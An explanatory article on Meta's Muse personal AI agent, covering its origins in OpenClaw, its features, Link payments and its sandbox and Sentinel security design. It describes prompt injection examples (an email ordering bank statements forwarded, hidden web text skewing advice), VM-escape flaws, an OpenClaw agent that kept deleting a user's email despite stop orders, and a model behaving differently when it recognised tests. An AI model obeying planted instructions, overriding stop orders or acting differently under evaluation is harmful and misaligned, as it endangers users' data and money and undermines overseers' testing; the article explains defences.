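# Muse, Meta's personal AI agent: its design, launch and first three months

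## What Muse is and where it came from

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. People give it access to accounts such as their email and calendar, then tell it what they need in ordinary messages. It can send an email, book a trip or buy something with the user's money, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Paul (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, that Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that programmers had started using earlier in the year.

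### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot produces text for a person to use, while an agent can also act on the person's behalf. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the example of answering a coworker's message. With a chatbot, the user pastes in the message, asks for a reply, reads the draft and sends it from their own mail program. An agent can find the message in the inbox, write an answer and send it before anyone has looked at it.

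Both products are built on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue any text it receives. By itself a language model can only write, so to make an agent, developers connect it to software that can carry out actions. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as "search the inbox" or "open this web page". The model writes a command for one of the tools, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text with another command, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs an answer from the user.

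Language models sometimes make up a statement and present it as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. If a chatbot gives a made-up opening time, the user wastes a trip at worst, but an agent may act on it by making a reservation, paying a deposit and writing to three friends.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model is working on, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them as though the user had written them, because it receives the user's instructions and the material as one run of text with no dependable boundary between them. For example, an attacker could send an email ordering an agent to forward the user's bank statements to a certain address. Anyone who can email a person can try this on an agent that reads that person's mail. Meta acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved, according to The Rundown AI's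 *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* (2026).

Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working while the user's phone is off. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and one physical server can run many of them, each with its own files and programs. Meta has also built Muse's security around the virtual machine, including a separate program, the Sentinel, that checks whatever Muse tries to send out.

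### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a research unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI as chief AI officer. Meta spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the unit (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). While the unit was rebuilding Meta's models, a single programmer outside the company built the agent that Meta later imitated.

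Peter Steinberger, an Austrian, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the first of several names. The program runs on the user's own computer and sends text to a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Users give it instructions through a messaging app. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, lists managing calendars, summarizing emails and sending reminders among OpenClaw's uses, and reports that a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News drew attention to it in late January 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its audience was technical, though. Users had to install and configure the program themselves and give it broad access to their accounts, and one of its maintainers warned people who could not use a command line to stay away from it.

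Technical skill did not guarantee safety either. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted her posts about it on 23 February. Yue had been using the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She then pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

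The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost in the process. The screenshot she posted shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 in the evening, told it not to do that at 6:01, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Nuclear option" that was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, killed the processes there.

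Accounts of what Yue lost disagree. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the agent deleted files from her Mac. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* reports that she lost her entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Yue's own posts and screenshot are the best evidence, and they concern only email, so the claim about Mac files looks like a mistake. She probably didn't lose her entire inbox either, given the keep list and the cutoff date. Hundreds of emails is plausible, but her posts give no number.

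Yue's rule that the agent should ask first existed only in the text the model was working from, so nothing enforced it once the software had shortened that text. The accident involved no attacker or prompt injection. An agent for the general public would need a check that still works when an instruction is missing from the model's text.

### Hatch and the models beneath it

Meta released the language model Muse Spark, its new unit's first product, on 8 April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta called the model a first step toward "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg's name for very capable AI that serves each person's own goals. Meta also acknowledged in the post that the model had performance gaps in "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". Long-horizon tasks take many steps over a long time, and they make up most of a personal agent's work.

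The April post also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested a near-final version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In its written reasoning, the model often identified a scenario as a test and concluded that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta's own follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behavior in a small share of alignment tests, none of them related to hazardous capabilities, and the company decided that this was no reason to hold back the release. If a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how an agent built with it will treat a real inbox. Apollo's result applies to the April model, however, and Muse launched on a later version.

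Meta was already working on the agent by 5 May, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was building a consumer version of OpenClaw under the internal name Hatch, partly because OpenClaw was too complicated for most people without technical training. Meta's engineers had built simulated copies of websites, including DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook, so they could test the agent without affecting real orders or mailboxes. One of The Information's sources said Meta wanted to begin internal testing by the end of June.

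That date is hard to reconcile with what Meta said later. Vishal Shah, the company's vice president of AI products, told Reuters at the launch that Meta had initially delayed the release in April to make the product more secure. As Paul reports it, the remark could mean that Meta had planned to release Muse in April, or that it decided in April to wait. The second reading fits better with a plan to start internal tests in June. Under the first, Meta would have nearly released an agent that it then held back for about five months. Shah said the extra work had brought Muse up to Meta's minimum requirements for model performance, safety, security and privacy. He added that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake.

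The model's performance changed over those months as Meta released three updates. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, and Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported Meta's claim that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Version 1.2 followed on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, noted that Meta had trained it jointly with a new coding agent, which he saw as more evidence that long sequences of tool use had become a model's most important ability. Version 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before Muse. Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* that its usability improvements would help with personal agents that work around the clock. At least the second and third updates directly targeted the weaknesses that Meta had named in April.

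Wang also called version 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models", but the New York Times's launch article, which ran in the Oman Observer as *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026), placed Muse Spark behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta was already developing a stronger model. The Information reported on 24 August, citing internal documents, that the company aimed to release a model called Watermelon in October and Hatch within several weeks. Zuckerberg had published a long essay that month promising everyone a capable personal agent.

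### The launch, and a crowd of similar names

Hatch became Muse on 8 September. Meta opened it to people aged 18 and over in the United States through iOS and Android apps, the website muse.ai, and WhatsApp, where users can message it like any other contact. Meta's *Introducing Muse* said that support for its smart glasses would come soon. Muse is free up to a usage limit, and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month raise that limit. It became available in the European Union in December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

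Muse is an agent that Meta built around a model called Muse Spark. The two are easy to confuse because Meta had already given the name Muse to a family of models. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), published on launch day, called the product "an agentic model powered by Muse Spark", which conflates the agent with the model. Programmers can use Muse Spark without using Muse. Meta also offers developers several other products under the Muse name. Google's agent Gemini Spark is unrelated to any of them.

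| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Muse | Meta's personal AI agent for consumers |
| Muse Spark | The language model that powers Muse, at version 1.3 when Muse launched |
| Muse Spark Open | A model for coding agents that anyone can download |
| Muse Glimmer | A downloadable model for agents that run on the user's own device |
| Muse Image | A model that generates and edits pictures |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | A model that turns speech into text |
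| Muse Code | A coding agent for programmers |

### Whether Muse was the first agent "for everyone"

Meta's announcement called Muse "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". This claim is wrong if it means that Muse was the first personal AI agent. OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, more than a year before Meta's announcement, and OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. Anthropic's Cowork could run recurring tasks by February 2026, although only while the user's computer was awake and the Claude desktop app was open (Willison, 2026).

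Google's Gemini Spark, presented on 19 May 2026, sixteen weeks before Muse, came closest to what Meta later offered. Gizmodo's *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark* (2026) read the announcement as an answer to the same open-source program. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) described a "24/7 personal AI agent" that works in the cloud while the user's laptop is closed, connects to the apps the user chooses, and asks before it spends money or sends an email. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reported that it runs on dedicated virtual machines, and nearly all of this description would also fit Muse.

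The "for everyone" part of the claim is better supported. Google first offered Gemini Spark to testers and then to American subscribers of its Ultra plan, and at the end of July it was still limited to paying Pro and Ultra subscribers, as Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) shows. OpenClaw was free to download but required technical skill. Muse had a free tier and required "no technical experience", a phrase repeated in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. Existing WhatsApp users could start without paying and without installing anything on their own computers, a combination that neither Gemini Spark nor OpenClaw offered.

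Still, on 8 September Muse was available only to adults in one country, not to "everyone". The New York Times made the more modest claim that this was one of the first times a major technology company had introduced an agent for the mass market, and the record supports it.

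## What Muse can do, from a request to a purchase

In its launch announcement, Meta gave planning a dinner party as an example of what Muse can do. The user has saved a recipe reel, a short cooking video, on Instagram. Muse turns it into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and accounts for the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. The example doesn't include ordering the groceries, but that would be a natural last step, since Meta also says that Muse can shop.

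### A dinner party, step by step

Muse needs access to the user's Instagram account to read the reel. It can then work out the ingredients and write the list without asking, because it isn't sending or buying anything. It can also suggest a menu on its own, using the recipe and what it remembers about the guests, such as a remark from months ago that one of them is a vegetarian.

Muse first has to stop at the invitations. To email them, it needs the user's permission to send mail from the account as well as read it, and it must still ask before sending. The request appears as a card in the chat with buttons to accept or reject it. Muse shows no card when it plans the menu, so the user has to notice if it has overlooked a guest's nut allergy.

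For the groceries, Muse can open a shop's website in its own browser, look for the items and fill the cart. It has to ask again before it pays.

The task therefore needs two approvals, not counting the initial access to the accounts. Meta kept the number low on purpose, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, which summarizes a design article by Meta. The designers expected that people who saw a prompt at every step would learn to approve everything, so Muse browses freely and stops only before actions that are hard to undo.

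This is how Meta describes the product, and how well such tasks go in practice is a matter for the reviewers who tried them.

### Connected services and permissions

Users can connect accounts such as email, calendars, finance, health and fitness, and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Muse reaches them through connectors, which exchange data directly with a service so that Muse doesn't have to click through its website. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta developed the first connectors with the companies that run the services, and that Muse also gets detailed written instructions, called skills, for each one. Muse can write its own connector for a service Meta has not covered, provided that the service accepts commands from other programs.

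Users decide how much access each connection gives. They can let Muse only read their email, or both read and send it. With read access alone, Muse could look up the guests' addresses and keep track of their replies, but the user would have to send the invitations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that the permissions also have time limits. Meta says users can change them or disconnect a service at any time. The Sentinel enforces these permissions.

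GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: what Muse may read in a connected account, whether Meta may use the user's conversations to improve its models, and whether a particular email or purchase may go ahead. Someone who rejects every purchase may therefore still be supplying Meta with training data. In the United States, Meta described the training setting as an opt-out, so training is on unless the user turns it off.

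### The browser, background work and negotiation

Many websites have no connector, so Muse uses them through the browser on its virtual machine, where it can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. If a site requires a password, the user can type it into that browser. Meta says the password then goes into secure storage, and that Muse can use it without seeing it.

Muse also has a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), so it can write small programs when a task requires them. It can produce documents, PDFs and web pages, as well as interactive "Artifacts" such as spending trackers and study guides, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Meta's designers considered a 2,000-word chat message the wrong format for something like a travel itinerary.

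The browser works on the widest range of sites but is probably the least reliable of these tools. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code on launch day, found that Muse looks for products in two ways. It can search the catalog of Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, and get exact data on each item. Otherwise it browses the web, which Kaziukėnas judged slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere, according to PPC Land.

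According to Sheasha, Muse can run scheduled jobs and subagents while the user is away. Subagents are extra agents that Muse starts to handle parts of a task in parallel. For the dinner party, Muse could check the inbox every morning and update the guest list. Meta says Muse contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. A Goals tab shows longer projects with Muse's plan for each. One of Meta's examples is a training plan that Muse adjusts as the user's life changes.

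Meta also says that Muse can negotiate, for example to sell a car for more or to lower a bill, but the company is the only source for this claim. Its announcement doesn't explain how Muse negotiates, or report how often it succeeds or how much money people gain.

Negotiation is also hard to reconcile with the approval rule, because Muse is supposed to check with the user before it sends an email, and haggling over a car could take ten emails. According to SiliconANGLE, the Sentinel compares each outgoing action with existing permissions and asks the user only when none applies. A user might then be able to approve a whole exchange with a buyer in advance, but would not see each offer before Muse makes it. Meta's announcement does not make clear whether negotiations work this way.

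Users can check all this work in an activity log, which they open by tapping Muse's avatar. The log also shows the permissions they have granted. Meta promises a complete record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do. Seeing the planned actions is especially useful for background work, because the user can object before Muse acts.

### Memory and unprompted suggestions

Muse saves what it learns about a user in memory files, so it can use a detail the user mentioned only once. This should help with the problem Summer Yue had with OpenClaw, which dropped an instruction when it shortened a long session. A fact in a file survives the shortening, but it helps only if Muse saved it correctly and looks it up at the right moment.

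Users can open and edit the memory files, or tell Muse to "forget" something specific. Meta's announcement does not explain whether forgetting a fact also removes the message Muse learned it from. If Muse can still read an old email that mentions a friend's allergy, it could presumably learn about the allergy again.

Muse also uses its memory to make unprompted suggestions. A promotional picture accompanying Constantin's article shows the message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" Other suggestions, based on the user's goals and habits, appear in an Ideas tab. Meta added the tab because early testers didn't know where to start with an agent that could do so much.

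The designers say they set a high bar for sending unrequested messages, which can easily become a nuisance. Users can adjust how proactive Muse is, give it a name and choose its avatar.

### Paying through Link

Muse normally pays for purchases through Link, a service that stores people's cards and bank accounts for use at many shops. Link belongs to the payments company Stripe, which says Link has over 300 million users worldwide. To let Muse spend money, the user connects a Link account, provides identification and payment details, and sets up a passkey, a digital key that a phone or computer uses after checking the owner's fingerprint or face.

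Link describes a purchase by an agent as follows:

1. The agent finds the item, puts it in the cart and goes to the checkout.
2. It sends Link a spend request, which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller.
3. The user approves or denies the request with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. A password is not enough.
4. Link places a hold for that amount on the user's real card or bank account and gives the agent a one-time card number.
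5. The agent pays the shop with this number, and Link charges the real account the final price.

If Muse requested $90 for groceries that came to $84, for example, the user would pay $84. Link's instructions give two deadlines for the approval, 30 minutes in one answer and 10 minutes in another. If the deadline passes, the request expires and the agent can send a new one.

Muse and the shop receive only the temporary card number, not the real one, and only Link can match that number to the underlying account. The temporary number is valid for the purchase the user approved, so a thief who later copied it from the shop's records could not use it again. This also limits the damage a prompt injection attack could do, since Muse has no permanent card number to reveal.

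At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse checks out with the payment method saved in Link instead of a temporary card. Stripe says that Muse never sees the underlying payment details here either. However, Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) allow Link to share the names and last four digits of the user's cards with an agent or the platform it runs on. Link may also share the user's name, email address, phone number, billing and shipping information, and order details.

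According to Stripe, Muse users approve each purchase's total in the chat. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*, a page about agents in general, also describes a looser option, where users can "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". The page lists Muse among the agents that work with Link, but the budget option probably doesn't apply to Muse, given what Stripe and Meta say about approvals.

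Kaziukėnas's inspection of the code supports their account. Kaziukėnas found three ways to pay: through Link, through Shopify, or by typing card details into a shop's ordinary payment form. The user sees an "Allow or Deny" choice before each of these, and can instead finish the purchase on the shop's own website.

When users approve a spend request, they approve an amount of money, and the agent may still buy the wrong product. Link holds users responsible for everything their agent buys, even if the agent accidentally orders a different product from the one it showed them. Stripe's terms likewise make an agent's transactions legally binding on the user. If Muse picks the wrong item, Link recommends contacting the agent's platform, in this case Meta, or returning the item to the shop. Link handles billing problems, such as a duplicate charge. It also caps how much an agent can spend in a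 day, and users cannot raise the cap.

### What the purchase protections cover

Meta says that Muse is the first AI agent with Link's purchase protections, a free insurance program. Link's *What's covered with protections?* lists three protections that also apply to ordinary Link purchases, plus a refund guarantee for purchases through Muse, which Meta calls a "return guarantee". A guarantee of this kind usually pays when a shop refuses to take back something the buyer no longer wants.

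None of the four protections covers groceries. Link's *What’s not covered for damage, loss, and theft protection?* excludes products that can spoil or be consumed. Link's *What’s not covered for return fee protection?*, *What’s not covered for price protection?* and *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* also exclude perishables.

| Protection | Most it pays per claim | Some of the exclusions |
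|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | Food, medications, tickets, gift cards, anything that happens during delivery |
| No-fee returns | $250 | Perishables, tickets, custom-made or used goods, defective items |
| Price protection | $500 | Perishables, used goods, "limited quantity" and close-out offers |
| Refund guarantee | $1,000 | Perishables, tickets, custom-made or used goods, defective items, software |

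The program protects airline tickets little better, although booking travel is one of Meta's main examples of what Muse can do. It suits purchases such as a coat or headphones, but it doesn't help if the headphones arrive broken or don't work, so the buyer depends on the shop. The refund guarantee might help someone whose agent ordered the wrong coat from a shop that won't take it back, but Link doesn't present any of the protections as insurance against an agent's mistakes.

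Paying with Link doesn't guarantee that a purchase qualifies for protection, according to Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026). Link confirms which protections apply only after the purchase, by email. The insurance agency Cover Genius handles claims. Stripe accepts no obligation to pay if the insurer refuses, and it can change or end the program at any time.

PPC Land questioned at launch whether the limits applied to Americans, because the version of Link's page it saw gave them in pounds. Link also publishes the same figures in dollars, and Stripe's terms contain a separate clause for purchases made in the United States with Muse, so American users seem to be covered. Coverage elsewhere is less certain. Link says the protections are available wherever Muse is, while Stripe's terms, effective on launch day, restrict them to US residents. The two statements agreed while Muse was available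 only in the United States. Now that they conflict, the terms are the safer guide because they are the contract.

### What had changed by December 2026

At launch, Meta promised support for Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, and for the password manager 1Password. Kaziukėnas found a Shopify payment route in the code that day, though code can be in an app long before users can use it. On 22 September, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported an agreement between Meta and Shopify. On 1 October, *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) still described the feature as coming "soon", and it is unclear whether it had arrived by early December.

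*1Password will let you hand your data security over* (Dent, 2026) reported that 1Password opened its service to AI agents, including Muse, on 22 October. Meta appears to have kept this promise. With 1Password, users don't have to type their passwords into Muse's browser one by one.

Muse can now also run on a dedicated device. In early December, Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) described Muse Charm, a keychain-sized Meta gadget with a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent with one touch.

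The biggest change was Muse's expansion to new regions. It reached the United Kingdom on 24 November, with support for local retailers and travel services (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). It reached the European Union on 7 December, and Meta advertised that launch with examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps.

It is unclear how Europeans will pay for that weekend through Muse, because Link offers its agent wallet only to people who created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore. Unless Link has since extended the list, most users in Britain and the EU will have to use another payment method or complete the purchase themselves.

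## How the secure virtual machine and the Sentinel work

Muse reads its user's private data, opens emails and web pages written by strangers, and can send data over the internet. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three abilities into handing over its user's data. Removing any of them would have defeated most of Muse's purpose, so Meta's engineers focused instead on limiting what a deceived agent can reach and checking whatever it tries to send.

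### The lethal trifecta

A theft of this kind depends on all three abilities. Suppose an attacker emails Muse an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. If Muse had no access to the statements, it would have nothing to forward. If it never read mail from strangers, it would not see the instruction. If it could not send anything, it might still collect the statements, but the attacker would not get them.

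Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", listed 17 AI products in which this weakness had been found by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The companies quickly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which the data could leave. The models themselves remained vulnerable to planted instructions, because nobody knows how to make them reliably immune.

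Some companies sell filters that try to recognize an attack before the model acts on it. Willison distrusts them and considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. An attacker can try more than once. If each malicious email has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

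Meta drew on Willison's post for its own guideline, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent may work unsupervised if it has no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and communicating with the outside world or changing something in it. If it needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the developers have to provide another reliable check. Muse needs supervision under this rule even to organize a dinner party, because it needs all three abilities to look up addresses, send the invitations and read the guests' replies.

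Meta trained Muse Spark to be aware of prompt injection, but its engineers did not rely on that training. Sheasha wrote that they designed the system to "assume the agent may be under attack" and to limit the damage. Under that assumption, the protections have to work even when Muse has started following an attacker's orders.

### One computer per user, divided in two

Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, which Meta calls the Muse Secure VM. It holds the agent, the user's files and the credentials for connected services. Meta says no other user's agent can reach it. An attacker who takes control of one person's Muse should therefore reach only that person's data. The isolation does little to protect that person, however, because the deceived agent is on the same machine as their email and calendar.

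Meta's engineers divided that machine again, into what Sheasha describes as two separate security domains. One, which he calls the runtime cell, contains the software that runs the agent, the user's working files, and every tool or program that Muse uses. The programs that guard the machine run outside the cell, where the more sensitive data is also stored.

This second division matters because Muse can write and run its own programs, and if deceived, it might write one to switch off whatever is restraining it. On a Linux computer, a program running as root, the administrator account, can normally stop any other program. Muse can have root powers inside its cell, but the rest of the machine treats it as a user with no special rights.

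The cell has its own copy of the operating system's files and its own virtual network connection. Meta also removed some of the powers that root normally has. For example, programs in the cell cannot inspect the memory of other programs or reconfigure the machine's network. If they could, Muse might be able to read a password from a guard program's memory or create a connection that bypassed the guards.

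One of the guard programs runs a separate set of AI models that check Muse Spark's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection and for what Meta calls frontier risk, the most serious dangers of advanced models. Willison's objection to filters applies to these models, since they will miss some attacks. They can still reduce the number that get through, and Muse cannot turn them off because they run outside the cell.

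The cell and the guard programs share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the cell. The program would still be inside the user's virtual machine, but the software that keeps virtual machines apart can have flaws too. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta's engineers found and hurried to fix several such flaws in the weeks before the launch. Escaping the virtual machine is much more serious than a successful attack on one person's agent, because it could give an attacker access to other users' machines or Meta's internal systems.

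### Credentials that Muse can use without seeing

Vellum, which sells a competing agent, explained in a product breakdown how Muse can log in to accounts without seeing the passwords. A separate program outside the cell stores the real credentials, and Muse works with stand-ins. For example, when Muse asks the calendar service for next week's appointments, its request contains a stand-in, which the Sentinel replaces with the real credential as the request leaves the machine.

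An attacker who tricked Muse into revealing all the user's login information it has would get only the stand-ins. This is safer than keeping passwords in a text file or in the agent's own memory, where one successful prompt injection could expose them all. The one-time card numbers from Link protect payments in a similar way.

Hiding a password does not protect the account from Muse itself. An attacker who wants someone's email does not need the password if Muse is already logged in and can be tricked into copying the messages. The protection also covers only credentials in the secure store. If a user once emailed an alarm code to a house sitter, Muse can read it in the mailbox.

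### The path of one email

The Sentinel has to handle the copied messages and the alarm code. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and Sheasha says Muse cannot override the Sentinel. The Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but outside the runtime cell.

David Singleton, vice president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the Sentinel checks each action against a list of permissions from the user or the system. His description is closer to a set of fixed rules than to a second language model that judges each case, which the name "Sentinel agent" in Meta's announcement might suggest. Fixed rules still apply when a planted instruction misleads a language model.

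The dinner party from Meta's announcement shows how this works. Muse has written an invitation to a guest called Anna and issues a command to send it from the user's email account. The command leaves the cell and goes to the Sentinel. Constantin reported that the Sentinel distinguishes commands that only read something from commands that change or send something, such as this one. According to Axios, the Sentinel can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user.

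If the user connected the email account for reading only, the Sentinel blocks the command regardless of what Muse has read or concluded, and Anna gets no invitation. The Sentinel would also block an attacker's order to forward bank statements from the same account.

If the user has allowed Muse to send email but no existing permission covers this invitation, the Sentinel refers it to the user, who sees an approval request. The invitation is held until the user answers. This should be the usual outcome, since Meta says Muse checks with people before it sends an email.

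If an existing permission covers the message, the Sentinel allows it without asking. It adds the real credential, the mail service accepts the command, and Anna receives the invitation. The Sentinel presumably handles Muse's requests to read the inbox the same way, since an agent that had to ask before opening each message would be impractical.

Once Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had lost her instruction to ask first, nothing else prevented it from deleting her email. The permissions that the Sentinel enforces are stored outside the model's text, so Muse can't break them even if it forgets them. Deleting a message on a mail server, like sending one, requires a command to leave the virtual machine, so the Sentinel would detect it. The outcome would depend on whether the user had given Muse a general permission to tidy the inbox.

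Singleton said that approval requests go directly to the user without passing through the model. If Muse wrote them, an attacker who controlled Muse could have it ask for permission to invite Anna while the actual command sent the bank statements to someone else. Bypassing the model should let the user see what Muse is about to do. Users still have to notice that something is wrong, which is harder when an attacker has chosen a recipient or a reason that looks ordinary.

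Email is also the easy case, because it obviously sends data. Willison points out that an agent has almost limitless ways to communicate, and that even a request to load a picture can pass information to whoever runs the server. Muse opens web pages all day, and each visit sends a request that can carry data in the same way.

According to Vellum, Meta deals with this by having the Sentinel track which programs on the machine have taken in untrusted material, such as the text of a web page, and mark them as "tainted". A tainted program can no longer use the network on its own, and a person has to approve its external actions. This rule follows directly from the trifecta, since it prevents an agent that has read a stranger's text from sending things out unsupervised.

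However, applying the rule strictly would make Muse very tedious to use. Comparing headphone prices in ten shops means reading ten untrusted pages, and Muse would have to stop for approval after the first. Since Muse is meant to browse freely, the Sentinel presumably lets a tainted program do some things without approval, such as open another page. If so, Muse's safety against malicious websites depends a good deal on those exceptions.

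### Why Muse doesn't ask about everything

Meta's designers kept the Sentinel's prompts rare so that users would not approve them by reflex, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. In theory, the safest design would refer every outgoing action to the user.

Anthropic has published evidence for it from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, since most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and deserve approval. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and supervised the agent much less diligently over time.

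Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often tell what a command will do. Muse is for people with no technical experience, who are likely to find it harder to judge an unfamiliar request. But Muse's main questions are easier, since most people can tell whether they want to send a particular email to Anna or spend $90 on groceries.

Approval requests are therefore more useful when they are rare, so Meta has to choose which actions justify an interruption. Emails and purchases are sensible choices, because nobody can take back an email and returning goods is a nuisance. A leak of private data is at least as hard to undo, but it may happen through an action that Muse normally performs without asking. The user then has no chance to refuse, and only the Sentinel's automatic rules can prevent the leak.

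Anthropic came to a similar view of its own product. It automated the approval of safer actions to reduce the number of prompts, and put most of its engineering effort into containment, meaning firm limits on what the agent can do. It also wrote that many of its most surprising security failures had happened in the containment. The same may turn out to be true of Muse, which has to rely on isolation and rules when it doesn't ask the user for approval.

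### Harm within the rules

The Sentinel can check whether Muse has permission to do something, but a permitted action can still be unwise. For example, someone selling a car might let Muse answer buyers' messages without asking each time. If a buyer's message persuaded Muse to reveal the seller's lowest acceptable price, the reply would go to an approved recipient through an approved account, so the Sentinel would have no obvious grounds to block it.

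Muse could cause this kind of harm without an attacker. It might misread a date and invite everyone for the wrong Saturday, and a user who approved the invitations without checking them would approve the mistake too. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave in unexpected ways after people have given them access to large amounts of personal data. Sheasha concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but expects the safety systems to make them much rarer and much less damaging.

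The Sentinel also offers little protection against attacks that try to mislead the user. Hidden text on a web page might lead Muse to recommend a certain brand of headphones, or to report that a hotel has no bad reviews. Muse would then give the user bad advice in the chat without sending anything suspicious to anyone. If it saved the false information in its memory files, the advice could stay bad for weeks. Meta's separate models might catch the hidden text before it reaches Muse Spark, but after that only the user could catch the error.

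People can reduce these risks by giving Muse less access. A read-only connection to an email account prevents it from sending or deleting messages by mistake, but people then have to send emails themselves. The activity log helps them find out what went wrong, though usually after the damage is done.

All of this depends on the layers working as Meta designed them, and outside researchers have reported cases in which they did not. On 22 September, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a flaw that Meta had not yet patched. Two months later, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a chain of flaws that a malicious web page could exploit.

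### What Meta can see

The virtual machine prevents users from accessing each other's data, but it does not prevent Meta from accessing it. Singleton told Wired that Meta's policies forbid the company to look inside users' virtual machines, although it would be technically possible, as SiliconANGLE reported. Users therefore depend on Meta to follow its rules and to catch any employee who breaks them. People place the same trust in most email providers, but Muse can bring a person's email, calendar, finances and health data together on one machine.

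Sheasha wrote that Muse also sends limited data off the machine in normal use, for inference and telemetry. Inference means running the language model, Muse Spark. The model does not run on the user's virtual machine, so when Muse reads an email to answer it, the relevant text has to be sent to the servers that run the model. Telemetry is information about how the software is performing, such as error reports.

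Separately, Meta trains on people's conversations by default. Most people never change a default setting, so this choice largely determines how much training data Meta gets. Opting out stops the training use, but the text still has to go to Meta's servers for Muse to work.

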